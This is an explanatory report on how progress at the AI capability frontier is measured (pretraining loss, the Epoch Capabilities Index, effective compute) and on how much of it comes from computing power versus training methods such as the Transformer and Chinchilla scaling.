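# Which kinds of AI engineering work move the capability frontier

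## What is the capability frontier, and how is its movement measured?

The capability frontier in artificial intelligence (AI) is the highest level of ability that any model has reached at a given time. Here, "model" means a large language model, a program with billions of adjustable numbers (parameters) that takes in and produces text and can operate other software when given the tools. Companies that train models at or near the frontier, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are called frontier labs. They often have stronger models than the ones they sell. In a chart of its training progress that OpenAI published in November 2026, an internal model was a further step ahead of the released GPT-6.2 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Public data therefore lag somewhat behind the frontier.

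Labs push the frontier by buying chips, inventing training methods, preparing data and writing practice tasks for their models. They and thousands of other companies also sell products that run on the resulting models. People disagree about how much each activity contributes, partly because the evidence is limited and partly because they mean different things by "contribute".

### From raw text to a working model

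Training starts with pretraining, in which engineers collect a very large corpus of text, split it into tokens (words or parts of words) and have the model predict each token from the ones before it. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make the correct tokens slightly more probable. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) describes this as training a compressor, because text that a model predicts well can be stored in fewer bits. Pachocki thinks most other techniques in modern AI only harness the intelligence that pretraining produces.

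Post-training is everything a lab does to the model after pretraining. It usually includes fine-tuning on sample answers, then reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and an algorithm adjusts it to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Each complete attempt is called a rollout. The task, the simulated workplace and the grader make up an RL environment. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that models learn at this stage to solve science problems, write code and act as a helpful and honest assistant, among other things.

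Inference means running the finished model to produce output. Reasoning models use a lot of computing at this stage because they write out long intermediate steps before they answer. A scaffold, also called a harness, is ordinary code around the model that gives it tools, memory and a procedure for working. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) writes that pretraining supplies knowledge, post-training lets the model access it, and the harness lets the model apply it. This summary is a useful starting point, but it doesn't fully fit Kaplan's list, in which RL teaches skills rather than only unlocking them.

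The engineering behind all this falls into roughly seven kinds of work:

- computing power, such as building a data centre and making tens of thousands of chips act as one machine;
- training methods, such as the Transformer, the network design that replaced older ones in language models;
- data, such as filtering junk out of web text before pretraining;
- RL environments, such as a copy of a software project with a planted bug and tests that grade the repair;
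- hardware and inference efficiency, such as rewriting low-level code so that a chip generates more tokens per second;
- scaffolds, shared tools and benchmarks, such as a program that lets a model run commands and keep notes;
- applications, such as a legal research service that runs on a model from a frontier lab.

The last of these belongs to the application layer, meaning products and services built on models trained by someone else or by another part of the same company. These kinds of work overlap. For example, RL consists largely of generating rollouts, so an engineer who speeds up inference for customers may also make training cheaper.

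### Frontier, catch-up and spread

AI engineering work can raise the best level that any model reaches. It can also let others reach an earlier level more cheaply (catch-up) or bring existing abilities to more users (spread). Discussions of AI progress often don't distinguish these effects, but a large measured gain in one is little evidence of a gain in the others.

Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, can greatly reduce the computing needed to reach a given capability without moving the frontier. An essay in the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, gives the example of DistilBERT, a small copy of the language model BERT. DistilBERT kept 97% of BERT's capabilities and took about 3% as much computing to train. Because it was still slightly worse than BERT, it did not move the frontier.

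The spread of AI capability is measured separately from the movement of the frontier. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) collected 21,024 posted prices for AI inference and adjusted them for model quality. The adjusted price fell by 0.73 log points a year, so a given level of ability cost roughly half as much after twelve months. However, the price buyers paid per completed task stopped falling, because reasoning models use more tokens. Both findings matter to a hospital or bank deciding whether to use AI, but both could hold whether the frontier is moving quickly or not at all.

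The effects are easy to confuse because one advance can produce all of them. A method that cuts the computing needed for a given ability by two thirds lets a follower match last year's best model at a third of the cost. A leader with the same method can spend as much as before and train a better model than anyone has yet. The result depends on who has the method and how they use the savings.

Even a speed-up at a frontier lab can be the lab catching up with a rival. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2024) later compared the labs in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread of notes begun that year. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024, around the arrival of reasoning models, and Anthropic's roughly doubled too, but only in late 2025. Each lab's rate doubled once, so the frontier was not moving four times as fast as before. Someone who looked only at Anthropic's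 curve in late 2025 could easily have mistaken its catching up for a second acceleration of the whole field.

### Pretraining loss

Tracking the frontier's movement requires a metric that stays useful for years, and two are in common use. The older one is pretraining loss, which measures how badly a pretrained model predicts text it has not seen.

Raschka explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". One gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". One does this for every token in the test text, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and averages:

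loss = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

Suppose a model assigned probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.1 to the correct token in three places. The negative natural logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.30, and the loss is their average, 1.46. A lower loss means better predictions. Raising e to the power of the loss gives the perplexity, 4.3, which corresponds to an even choice among about four tokens. Papers therefore also call the loss log-perplexity.

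Loss is a useful measure because it keeps falling smoothly even when scores on exam-style tests can rise no further, and Kaplan notes that researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. It also isolates pretraining, since RL doesn't affect it. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) describes OpenAI's published figures, which cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on one fixed set of text that OpenAI took from its own codebase and kept out of training.

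Isolating pretraining is also the measure's main defect. Mowshowitz objects that such a measure leaves out "at least half the picture". For example, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

Comparing models from different labs is even harder because each model family has its own tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, and an average per token depends on where the cuts fall. In *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark*, Taylor and McCoy tested 19 models from five families on the same text and found that tokenizer differences alone can shift perplexity by up to 21.6%. Researchers can correct for this, but OpenAI's chart may not, even though the company changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

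The choice of test text could also affect the results. Critics of the OpenAI chart note that newer models train on more code, so a test on code might make them look better than they are. Ivanov checked this in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* by testing 19 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) on web text, code and a mixed collection. The three sets of results correlated strongly, so the objection seems minor if closed models behave the same way. Loss can also fail to reflect ability. In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that never outputs the letter Z has infinite perplexity but could still be arbitrarily capable.

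Finally, a model's loss does not show what the model can do. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky complained, in a remark that Mowshowitz quotes, that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's axis.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Another approach is to test what models can do, but any one benchmark, or standard test, works only for a few years. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam from 2020, is typical. The newsletter Understanding AI reports scores of 32.4% for GPT-2 (guessing gives 25%), 43.9% for GPT-3, 86.4% for GPT-4 and 90.2% for GPT-4.1 in 2025. Around 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a legitimate score cannot go much above 93%. The test cannot separate bad models from terrible ones near the bottom of its range, or good models from superb ones near the top.

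*A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by combining many benchmarks. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is based on this method and gives each model a single ability score. It now draws on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

The stitching relies on models that have been tested on more than one benchmark. Suppose model A scores 50% on an easy benchmark and 10% on a hard one. Those scores show roughly how far apart the two benchmarks are in difficulty. If model B scores 50% on the hard one, its capability is above A's by about that distance, even though B was never tested on the easy one. With enough such overlaps, benchmarks from the GPT-3 era and from 2026 end up on one scale.

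Epoch AI's *Methodology* makes this exact with a formula from educational testing, where examiners have long had to compare students who took different papers:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, which is its ECI. D is the benchmark's difficulty, on the same scale, and α is the benchmark's slope. When C equals D the expected score is 50%. The slope sets how fast scores climb around that point. Two benchmarks, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, have the same difficulty of 145.4 but very different slopes:

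| Expected result | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from benchmark scores alone, without assumptions about release dates or computing power. It then sets the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5, and reports a range of plausible values for every other model.

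There is decent evidence that a single number is a fair summary of a model's capabilities. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks, and 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories, so models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. The correlation is imperfect, however, and a model that is far ahead only in mathematics can look unremarkable on the index.

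Ho and colleagues also acknowledge that developers can tune models to particular benchmarks without making them better in general, that few benchmarks are nearly as messy as real work, and that scores vary with how the tester runs the model. The index also requires at least four scores between 10% and 90%, so a model that scores above 90% on most available tests may not get a value, which is a drawback for tracking the frontier.

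The order of models on such a scale is more reliable than the distances between them. Zhu built a similar ability scale and then removed the benchmarks that an audit had flagged for contamination, meaning that test material may have leaked into training data. The ranking of models hardly changed (a correlation of 0.998), but the spacing changed enough to move the estimated yearly fall in prices by 0.49 log points, which is large next to the headline figure of 0.73. So it is usually safe to say that one model is ahead of another, but a claim like "progress was twice as fast this year" depends heavily on which benchmarks are included.

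### Compute-equivalent gain and effective compute

Neither yardstick says why a model improved. To compare a better data filter with a bigger data centre, researchers convert both into one currency, computing power. The unit is FLOP, a single arithmetic operation, and the number of FLOP that go into training one model is its training compute. The compute-equivalent gain of an improvement is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to match its effect. From this follows a second quantity:

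effective compute = compute-equivalent gain × training compute

A method with a gain of 3 makes a training run of 10^25 FLOP perform like a 3 × 10^25 FLOP run using older methods. This is the method's frontier effect. Its catch-up effect is that a lab can match the performance of an older 10^25 FLOP run with about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. When two improvements don't interfere with each other, their gains multiply, so adding a data filter with a gain of 2 brings the total gain to 6.

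Such gains are called software progress, which means any change that lets a model reach a given ability with less training compute. Older papers call all of this algorithmic progress, which is misleading because much of it may come from better data. Here, algorithmic progress means only the part that comes from methods. Ho and colleagues estimate software progress as a whole at about sixfold a year, though any such figure is very uncertain.

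The simple formula has two difficulties. First, a gain depends on how ability is measured. A change worth a factor of 3 on pretraining loss may be worth more or less on a coding test, and the gain has no sensible value if no affordable amount of extra pretraining would have produced the ability in question. Second, some improvements are scale-dependent, meaning their gain changes with the amount of training compute. In experiments that the Epoch AI essay cites, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM, an older design, was a factor of 6.3 at 10^15 FLOP and 26 at 3 × 10^16 FLOP.

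### Share, marginal value and counterfactual

If a lab's training compute grows by a factor of 4 and software progress contributes another factor of 6, effective compute grows by a factor of 24. Because the factors multiply, each one's share of the credit is proportional to its logarithm, which gives about 44% to compute and 56% to software. Most published estimates are shares of past progress like these.

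When an algorithm's benefit depends on scale, progress can't be divided cleanly between algorithms and compute. In the Transformer example, suppose we start from an LSTM at 10^15 FLOP. Switching to the Transformer alone multiplies effective compute by 6.3, and raising the compute alone multiplies it by 30. Doing both multiplies it by 30 × 26, or 780, because the Transformer's gain is 26 at the larger scale. If the two gains were independent, the total would be 189. The extra factor of about four comes from combining the two changes, and any division of it between them is a convention.

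A share is also a poor guide to the marginal contribution, which is what one more engineer or one more dollar would add now. That depends on what is currently scarce. If researchers are waiting for chips to test their ideas, hiring another researcher adds little, however much past progress came from ideas. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, treats this as an open problem for AI research. Recent gains from extra labour count against the strongest claims that a shortage of computing for experiments holds back progress, but the shortage could still limit progress later.

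The counterfactual contribution of a piece of work is the gap between the frontier today and the frontier as it would have been without that work. If a second lab was three months from the same discovery, the first lab's contribution is at most about three months of lead, even if the method itself produces an enormous gain. The two accelerations that nostalgebraist describes came roughly a year apart. If both came from RL for reasoning, OpenAI's head start may have been worth more than a year to the field, because Anthropic could watch OpenAI succeed and might have taken much longer without the example. Similarly, a dollar of revenue from an AI application may pay for training, but it moves the frontier only to the extent that investors would not have provided that dollar anyway.

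## How much of the progress comes from computing power?

Researchers can't observe software progress directly, so they estimate it by subtraction. They work out how fast training compute has grown, measure how much better the models have become, and credit software with whatever improvement the extra compute doesn't explain. Economists estimate productivity growth in much the same way, by subtracting the contributions of capital and labour from the growth of output. Any error in the figures for compute or ability carries over into the estimate of software progress.

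The compute figure is easy to get for a model whose developer publishes its size. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 10 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP. Frontier labs usually keep these numbers secret, so outsiders have to infer them from clues such as how many chips a lab had and what it charges for inference.

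A lab can measure its software progress much more precisely than outsiders can, because it knows how its old methods perform at different scales. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers. A company trains its best model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. Its researchers use the scaling curve for the 2025 methods, which shows the expected performance at each amount of compute, to work out that those methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the new model. Software progress over the year is 10^26 divided by 3 × 10^25, or about 3. (The answer would be somewhat lower if the company compared both sets of methods at the 2025 amount of compute, since some methods help more at larger scale.) Davidson guesses that rumours of tenfold yearly gains inside labs come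 from calculations like this. Outsiders don't have the scaling curves, so they fit statistical models to the results that many developers have published.

### The founding study

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) set the standard form for this kind of accounting in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. They gathered results for more than 400 language models on three long-established test texts, two from Wikipedia and one called the Penn Treebank. For about 231 of the models, they found all the data they needed, which were perplexity, publication date, number of parameters and amount of training data. The models date from 2012 to 2023, and the largest took over a hundred million times as much compute as the smallest.

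The study starts from a scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain even for a perfect model, because text is partly unpredictable. The term with N is the error from the model's limited size, and the term with D is the error from its limited data. A, B, α and β are constants that researchers estimate from experiments.

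This law has no place for better methods, so Ho and colleagues added the publication date:

L = E + (A/N^α) × e^(−a(Y − Y₀)) + (B/D^β) × e^(−b(Y − Y₀))

Y is the year of publication and Y₀ is a fixed reference year. If a is greater than zero, a later model has a smaller size-related error than an earlier model with the same number of parameters, as if it had more parameters. The constant b does the same for data. In effect, the equation's measure of software progress is how much a model's date helps to predict its loss once its size and data are known.

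The constants then give doubling times. Software doubles the effective number of parameters every (α/a) × ln 2 years, and the effective amount of data every (β/b) × ln 2 years. Compute is proportional to parameters times data, so the two rates add up:

1/T_compute = 1/T_parameters + 1/T_data

For example, if effective parameters doubled every 24 months and effective data every 12 months, effective compute would double every 8 months.

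The compute needed to reach a given loss was estimated to halve every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a fall by a factor of about 2.7 a year, with an interval of 1.8 to 6.3. Even this range may be too narrow, because the team tested around 90 versions of the equation and chose one that predicted left-out models well. Pooling the ten best versions barely changed the central estimate, to 7.8 months, but widened the interval to 1.5 to 17.6 months. A halving time of 1.5 months would mean a 256-fold improvement every year.

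To find compute's share, the study compared this rate with an earlier finding that training compute had doubled about every six months. It estimated that between 2014 and 2023, software progress contributed a factor of 22,000 and compute grew by a factor of about a million. On a logarithmic scale, compute accounts for about 58% of the combined gain.

Ho and colleagues also used Shapley values, a technique from game theory for dividing credit for a joint result. The technique adds the contributing factors in every possible order and averages how much each one lowers perplexity when it is added. It attributes 60% to 95% of the improvement to compute, depending on which two models are compared. Larger models and more data account for 81% of the improvement between a 2012 recurrent network (an older design) and GPT-3, and 93% between a 2018 Transformer and GPT-3. The second share is probably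 higher because spending on compute had accelerated by then.

So compute was the larger contributor on both counts, although the evidence is weaker than the precise percentages suggest. No pair of models in the dataset shows a saving of 22,000 times, or even 10,000, partly because a direct comparison would require a huge model trained with 2014 methods, and nobody in 2014 paid to train one. Developers also tended to adopt better methods and bigger budgets at the same time, which makes their effects hard to separate with a regression. The study covers only pretraining and stops in 2023, before reasoning models.

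### Later estimates and their critics

More recent estimates of software progress are mostly higher. At the low end, Epoch AI has estimated that new training techniques and better data together cut development cost by a factor of three each year. In the Rosetta Stone paper, Ho and colleagues used their combined benchmark scale instead of perplexity and got the figure of about six. Some increase is to be expected, because benchmark scores also reflect post-training.

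Aaron Scher's estimate is much larger. Using models from 2023 to 2025, Scher estimated that the least training compute needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling by a factor of 16 to 60 a year. This is a measure of catch-up, so it includes distillation and other shortcuts that don't move the frontier.

Critics also doubt that catch-up is that fast. The calculation starts from an early model that reached the level in question and whose compute is known or can be estimated. Critics point out that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3, which both took a lot of compute for what they could do, have a large influence on the result. If the starting point is an inefficient model, an ordinary model that matches it a year later looks like a large advance in efficiency.

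Parker Whitfill has raised a more general version of this problem, which is that labs differ in how efficiently they use compute. Suppose lab A has always needed five times as much compute as lab B to reach the same ability, and neither has improved. If the data contain an early model from A and a later one from B, the regression will show a fivefold gain over time. The usual equation has a term for the date but none for the lab, so a difference between labs looks like progress over time.

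Such gaps between labs do seem to exist. xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model had used, but evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, according to the newsletter Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Some observers suspect that xAI lacked its rivals' algorithmic improvements. But the objection doesn't show whether the published rates are too high or too low. If the more efficient labs also publish least about their models, the later part of the dataset could be missing the best methods, which would make the rates too low.

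Anson Ho, first author on both papers, has worked on this question for years, and his estimate is still very uncertain. In 2026 he guessed that software progress is about tenfold a year, with a range of 2 to 50.

It matters a lot for the split. Suppose training compute grows by a factor of 4 a year and software progress contributes a factor of 3. Compute's share of logarithmic progress is then:

ln 4 / (ln 4 + ln 3) = 1.39 / (1.39 + 1.10) = 56%

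The same calculation with other published rates gives:

| Software progress per year | Basis | Compute's share |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | low end of Anson Ho's range | 67% |
| 3 times | Epoch AI's figure for development cost | 56% |
| 6 times | Rosetta Stone paper | 44% |
| 10 times | Anson Ho's central guess | 38% |
| 50 times | high end of Anson Ho's range | 26% |

Compute contributes more than software only if software progress is slower than fourfold a year. The range of uncertainty for software progress extends well above and below that rate, so any single percentage, including the 58% from the 2024 study, is weak evidence of which contributes more.

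### The loss curves

OpenAI released its pretraining loss curve on November 22, 2026, and Anthropic released its own on December 4, which gave outsiders some of the data they had been missing.

Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's curve shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. Loss started to improve again with GPT-5.3, and had fallen a long way by GPT-6.2. Cotra and Denain, who work at METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, fitted two straight lines to the points. Log-perplexity fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Perplexity itself fell by about 2% a year in the first period and about 14% a year in the second.

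The steep line covers only nine months, and the factor of seven comes from dividing by a very small number. If the earlier decline had been 0.03 a year instead of 0.022, the factor would be about five. According to a Swedish news report, Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR now gives a range of four to ten, depending on how one fits the trend. Mowshowitz also mentions the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the shape could be an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts it, but OpenAI concedes that its test set is small.

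The flat stretch shows how much the accounting depends on the measure of progress. By OpenAI's loss, there was hardly any progress between 2023 and 2025, whether from compute or from software. But Epoch AI calculates that the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by 14 points a year after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. The index reflects gains from RL that the loss does not measure.

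GPT-5 very likely took less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), because OpenAI chose to do more post-training on a smaller model. If so, software accounts for all of the improvement between the two models and also made up for the reduction in compute.

It's less clear what caused the steep part. The obvious explanation is that OpenAI's research has sped up, but *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), written under a pseudonym on the forum LessWrong, argues for a more mundane one. On this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problems, applied a backlog of improvements, and made several larger runs in quick succession with computing power that was already available. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model codenamed Spud, from around March 2026, as two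 years of research coming to fruition at once, and the curve bends at almost exactly that time. gw calls this explanation "the null hypothesis to beat" but doesn't claim that it is definitely true.

I would expect such a burst to slow down once the backlog is used up, whereas a real speed-up in research should last.

 The loss data can't yet tell the two apart.

OpenAI plotted loss against dates, so its chart doesn't separate the effect of compute from that of software. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. If the newer models lie further along the old scaling curve on that chart, the improvement came from more compute alone. If they lie below the curve, the vertical gap is software progress.

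Anthropic's loss curve runs from Claude 1, in 2023, to three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. Techkoll reports that METR also sees a faster fall in 2026 in this curve, but a less distinct one. Anthropic's loss had kept declining during the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat, so its curve bends less. The two companies used different test texts, so one can't compare the levels of their curves.

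METR finds no matching break in the Epoch Capabilities Index or in its own capability index. Three of its researchers offer a hypothesis to explain this. Models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, and improving at this can raise benchmark scores while the underlying model's loss barely changes. If OpenAI's gains came mainly from this skill until 2025 and mainly from pretraining in 2026, a capability index could rise steadily throughout.

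### Most 2026 Claude models took less than 10^26 operations

Anthropic's other disclosure is more relevant to the split. Kaplan wrote that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and that many took considerably less. backslashN (2026) points out in *backslashN's Shortform* that this figure includes RL as well as pretraining, citing a clarification from Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish.

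According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), McCandlish said outsiders generally overestimate the compute used for Claude, and much of the recent gain in ability came from better algorithms. McCandlish also said Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, though it can't see their figures. If so, that is the kind of difference between labs that Whitfill warned about.

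The claim about algorithms has some outside support. METR examined Anthropic's internal data and concluded that capability had begun to rise faster, and that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. dprkay (2026) quotes this conclusion in *dprkay's Shortform* but isn't sure how much it rules out. The data also fit a one-off jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, a larger class of model, followed by a trend about 1.6 times as steep as before. A bigger model could explain part of the jump even if training compute was growing no faster than usual.

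"Most" allows exceptions, which may include the best models. In a reply to backslashN, the LessWrong writer Vladimir Nesov notes that the statement is compatible with Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's strongest models, having used more than 10^26 FLOP. Nesov had earlier estimated that the Opus 4 models began with a training run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP, about what 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips could deliver. Nesov now guesses about half as many chips. To make the new guess fit Anthropic's prices, Nesov also had to revise assumptions about the model's size, the number format used in training, how fully the chips were used, and how many tokens the model saw per parameter. Outside estimates of training compute often depend on several guesses like these.

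The effect of such a correction on an estimate of software progress depends on where the error was. Suppose outsiders believed that a lab's training compute was growing fourfold a year and its effective compute 24-fold, which leaves a factor of 6 for software. If training compute was only doubling each year but the 24-fold figure is right, software must have contributed a factor of 12, and compute's share of the progress drops from 44% to 22%.

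But if outsiders had overestimated every model's compute by the same factor, the error would not change the growth rate or the split between compute and software. Kaplan's figure is an upper limit for one year's models and doesn't cover earlier ones, so outsiders can't use it to calculate Anthropic's rate of software progress.

For catch-up, the correction can work in the opposite direction. Suppose a follower uses 10^25 FLOP to match a Claude model. If the Claude model took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, the follower needed 30 times less. If it really took 8 × 10^25, the follower needed only 8 times less, and using the higher number would make catch-up look much faster than it was.

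The evidence suggests that compute contributed more than software to pretraining progress until about 2023, and that software has since become at least as important at some labs. The evidence for this change is strongest at Anthropic, where METR has seen internal data. It is still a guess for the frontier as a whole, because neither Google DeepMind nor OpenAI has published comparable compute figures.

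### What the remainder contains

Even a perfect estimate of software progress would not show which kinds of work produced it. The estimate covers all the progress that computing power doesn't explain, so it combines new architectures, better optimisers, cleaner data and RL environments. Ho and colleagues say their equation can't distinguish an improvement in the data from an improvement in how well a model learns from data, because both increase the same term, b.

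They did try to isolate one innovation, the Transformer, by giving Transformer models an extra term in the equation. They estimated that its gain was equivalent to using 7.2 times as much compute, or roughly a fifth of all software progress over nine years. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 3.3 to 45.7, even though the Transformer is probably the most important single change of the period and 103 of the models in the dataset use it. The method could not isolate a smaller improvement that a few labs adopted at different times and never announced.

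The accounting also separates compute from software too cleanly. For example, when engineers write software that makes better use of existing chips, the gain counts as additional training compute, and a careless analyst could count it again as software progress.

A bigger complication is that labs need computing power to find better methods. Frontier companies use a lot of compute on experiments to test which training recipes work best, according to an analyst quoted in Transformer. Sholto Douglas, an RL researcher at Anthropic, has explained that a lab wants to be sure of its algorithms before it commits to a long and expensive run. The compute figure for the final run excludes these experiments. If a lab uses a year's worth of chips on experiments and finds a method with a threefold gain, the whole gain counts as software progress and none of it as a contribution from the chips.

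A 38% share for training compute is therefore compatible with a much larger role for computing power overall, or with a smaller one if most of the experiments were unnecessary. To find out what a particular method or dataset contributed, researchers have to train models with and without it and compare the results.

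## Which training methods produced the efficiency gains?

The most direct test of a training method is an ablation. Researchers take a working recipe, swap one component for its older version, and measure how much more compute the model needs to reach the same loss. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) did this with well-known language model innovations to find out which ones made up the 22,000-fold gain in compute efficiency that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had inferred for 2012 to 2023.

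Most of the innovations improved efficiency only slightly. Two changes produced nearly all of the efficiency gains the team could trace, and both help labs with a lot of compute far more than labs with little.

### Taking a small Transformer apart

The team started with a modern Transformer of 3.6 million parameters, about 50,000 times smaller than GPT-3. They reverted one component at a time and compared how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that all the versions could reach. They also tuned the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) for each version, because an older component can look worse than it is when the settings suit its replacement.

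| Component | Change | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Activation function, the non-linear step inside each layer | SwiGLU instead of GeLU | 1.17 |
| Positional encoding, which marks where each token stands in the text | rotary instead of sinusoidal | 1.44 |
| Normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside the model in a workable range | before each block instead of after it | 1.87 |
| Learning-rate schedule, which varies the learning rate during training | cosine decay instead of earlier schedules | under 1.05 |
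| Optimiser, the rule that turns prediction errors into adjustments | AdamW instead of SGD | 1.67 |

Papers that introduced new training methods generally reported larger gains than later comparisons found. Comparisons between optimisers, for example, depend heavily on the training settings. SGD does very badly on Transformers when the model processes many text samples before each adjustment (a large batch), and researchers long thought it was inherently worse. With small batches and a few other changes, most of the gap disappears.

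Multiplying these gains together overstates their combined effect. The team built a "Retro" Transformer that used the older activation function, positional encoding, normalisation and schedule all at once. The product of the separate gains predicts that the modern version would be 3.55 times as efficient, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. When they included the earlier step from LSTMs to Transformers, the predicted gain was 21.7 times and the measured gain was 7.9 times.

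Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine would run worse than it did in a Model T because the other parts don't fit it, so the test exaggerates how much better modern engines are. Adding up the gains from a list of published methods is likely to exaggerate progress in the same way. Ten methods with a measured gain of 1.3 each would multiply to a factor of about 14, but the real total could be much smaller.

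The 1.33 estimate is uncertain. It comes from lines fitted through runs at several model sizes, but reading the gain off individual training curves gives 2.7. Either figure leaves almost all of the 22,000 unexplained.

### From LSTMs to Transformers

An LSTM reads text one token at a time and keeps a running memory of what came before. A Transformer processes all the tokens of a passage at once during training, and each token can draw directly on any earlier one. To compare them, the team trained both designs at a range of sizes, with Transformers from 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, and fitted a curve to the best loss at each amount of compute C:

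loss − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

The 1.9 is the part of the loss that no model could remove, and A is a constant for each design. The exponent α sets how quickly the rest of the loss falls as compute grows. It was 0.093 for the modern Transformer, 0.089 for the Retro Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM.

The two Transformers have nearly the same exponent, so the improvements made since 2017 increase efficiency by about the same factor at every scale the team tested. The LSTM's exponent is clearly lower. When a Transformer gets ten times as much compute, an LSTM needs 10^(0.093/0.067), or about 24 times as much, to match the improvement, so the Transformer's advantage grows by a factor of about 2.4 with every tenfold increase in its compute.

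Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated a single 7.2-fold efficiency gain from the Transformer in their regression. That is close to what these experiments show for tiny models, but far below what the curves imply for large ones.

### From Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling

The other large gain came from correcting a mistake about how to divide compute between model size and training data. With a fixed amount of compute, a lab can train a large model on little text or a smaller model on more. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues published a rule that put most of any extra compute into a larger model. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and data should grow at about the same rate. People call this Chinchilla scaling, after the model Hoffmann's team trained to demonstrate it.

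Kaplan's rule and Chinchilla scaling differ greatly at the frontier. Under Kaplan's rule, a training run of 10^24 FLOP would use about 1.2 trillion parameters and 140 billion tokens. Under the formula that Gundlach and colleagues use for Chinchilla scaling, the same run would use about 41 billion parameters and 4 trillion tokens.

Without training any models for this comparison, the team put both recommendations into the scaling law that relates loss to parameters and tokens, and calculated how much compute the corrected rule would need to match the loss under Kaplan's. By their formula, the correction saves no compute at 10^19 FLOP, where the two rules agree, but it reduces the compute needed by a factor of about 3.4 at 10^22 FLOP and about 18 at 10^24.

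This calculation assumes that labs followed Kaplan's rule before 2022. Gundlach later wrote in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026) that older models may have been trained much less efficiently than the rule implies. If so, learning to use data properly produced a larger gain than the calculation shows.

### The total

In the current version of the paper, all the changes together account for a 3,360-fold efficiency gain by 2023, or a factor of about 2.1 per year. The LSTM-to-Transformer switch and the Chinchilla correction make up 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 1,260. The other changes contribute a factor of about 2.7. Most of that remainder comes from an estimate in other papers that mixture-of-experts models, which run only a few of their many sub-networks for each token, need half as much training compute.

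The first version of the paper had a higher total, 6,930, which Gundlach and colleagues still give in their abstract for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. The share from scale-dependent changes was almost the same in both versions. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses the earlier figures and finds that scale-independent gains amount to a factor of about 2.6 over the whole period, or 9% a year.

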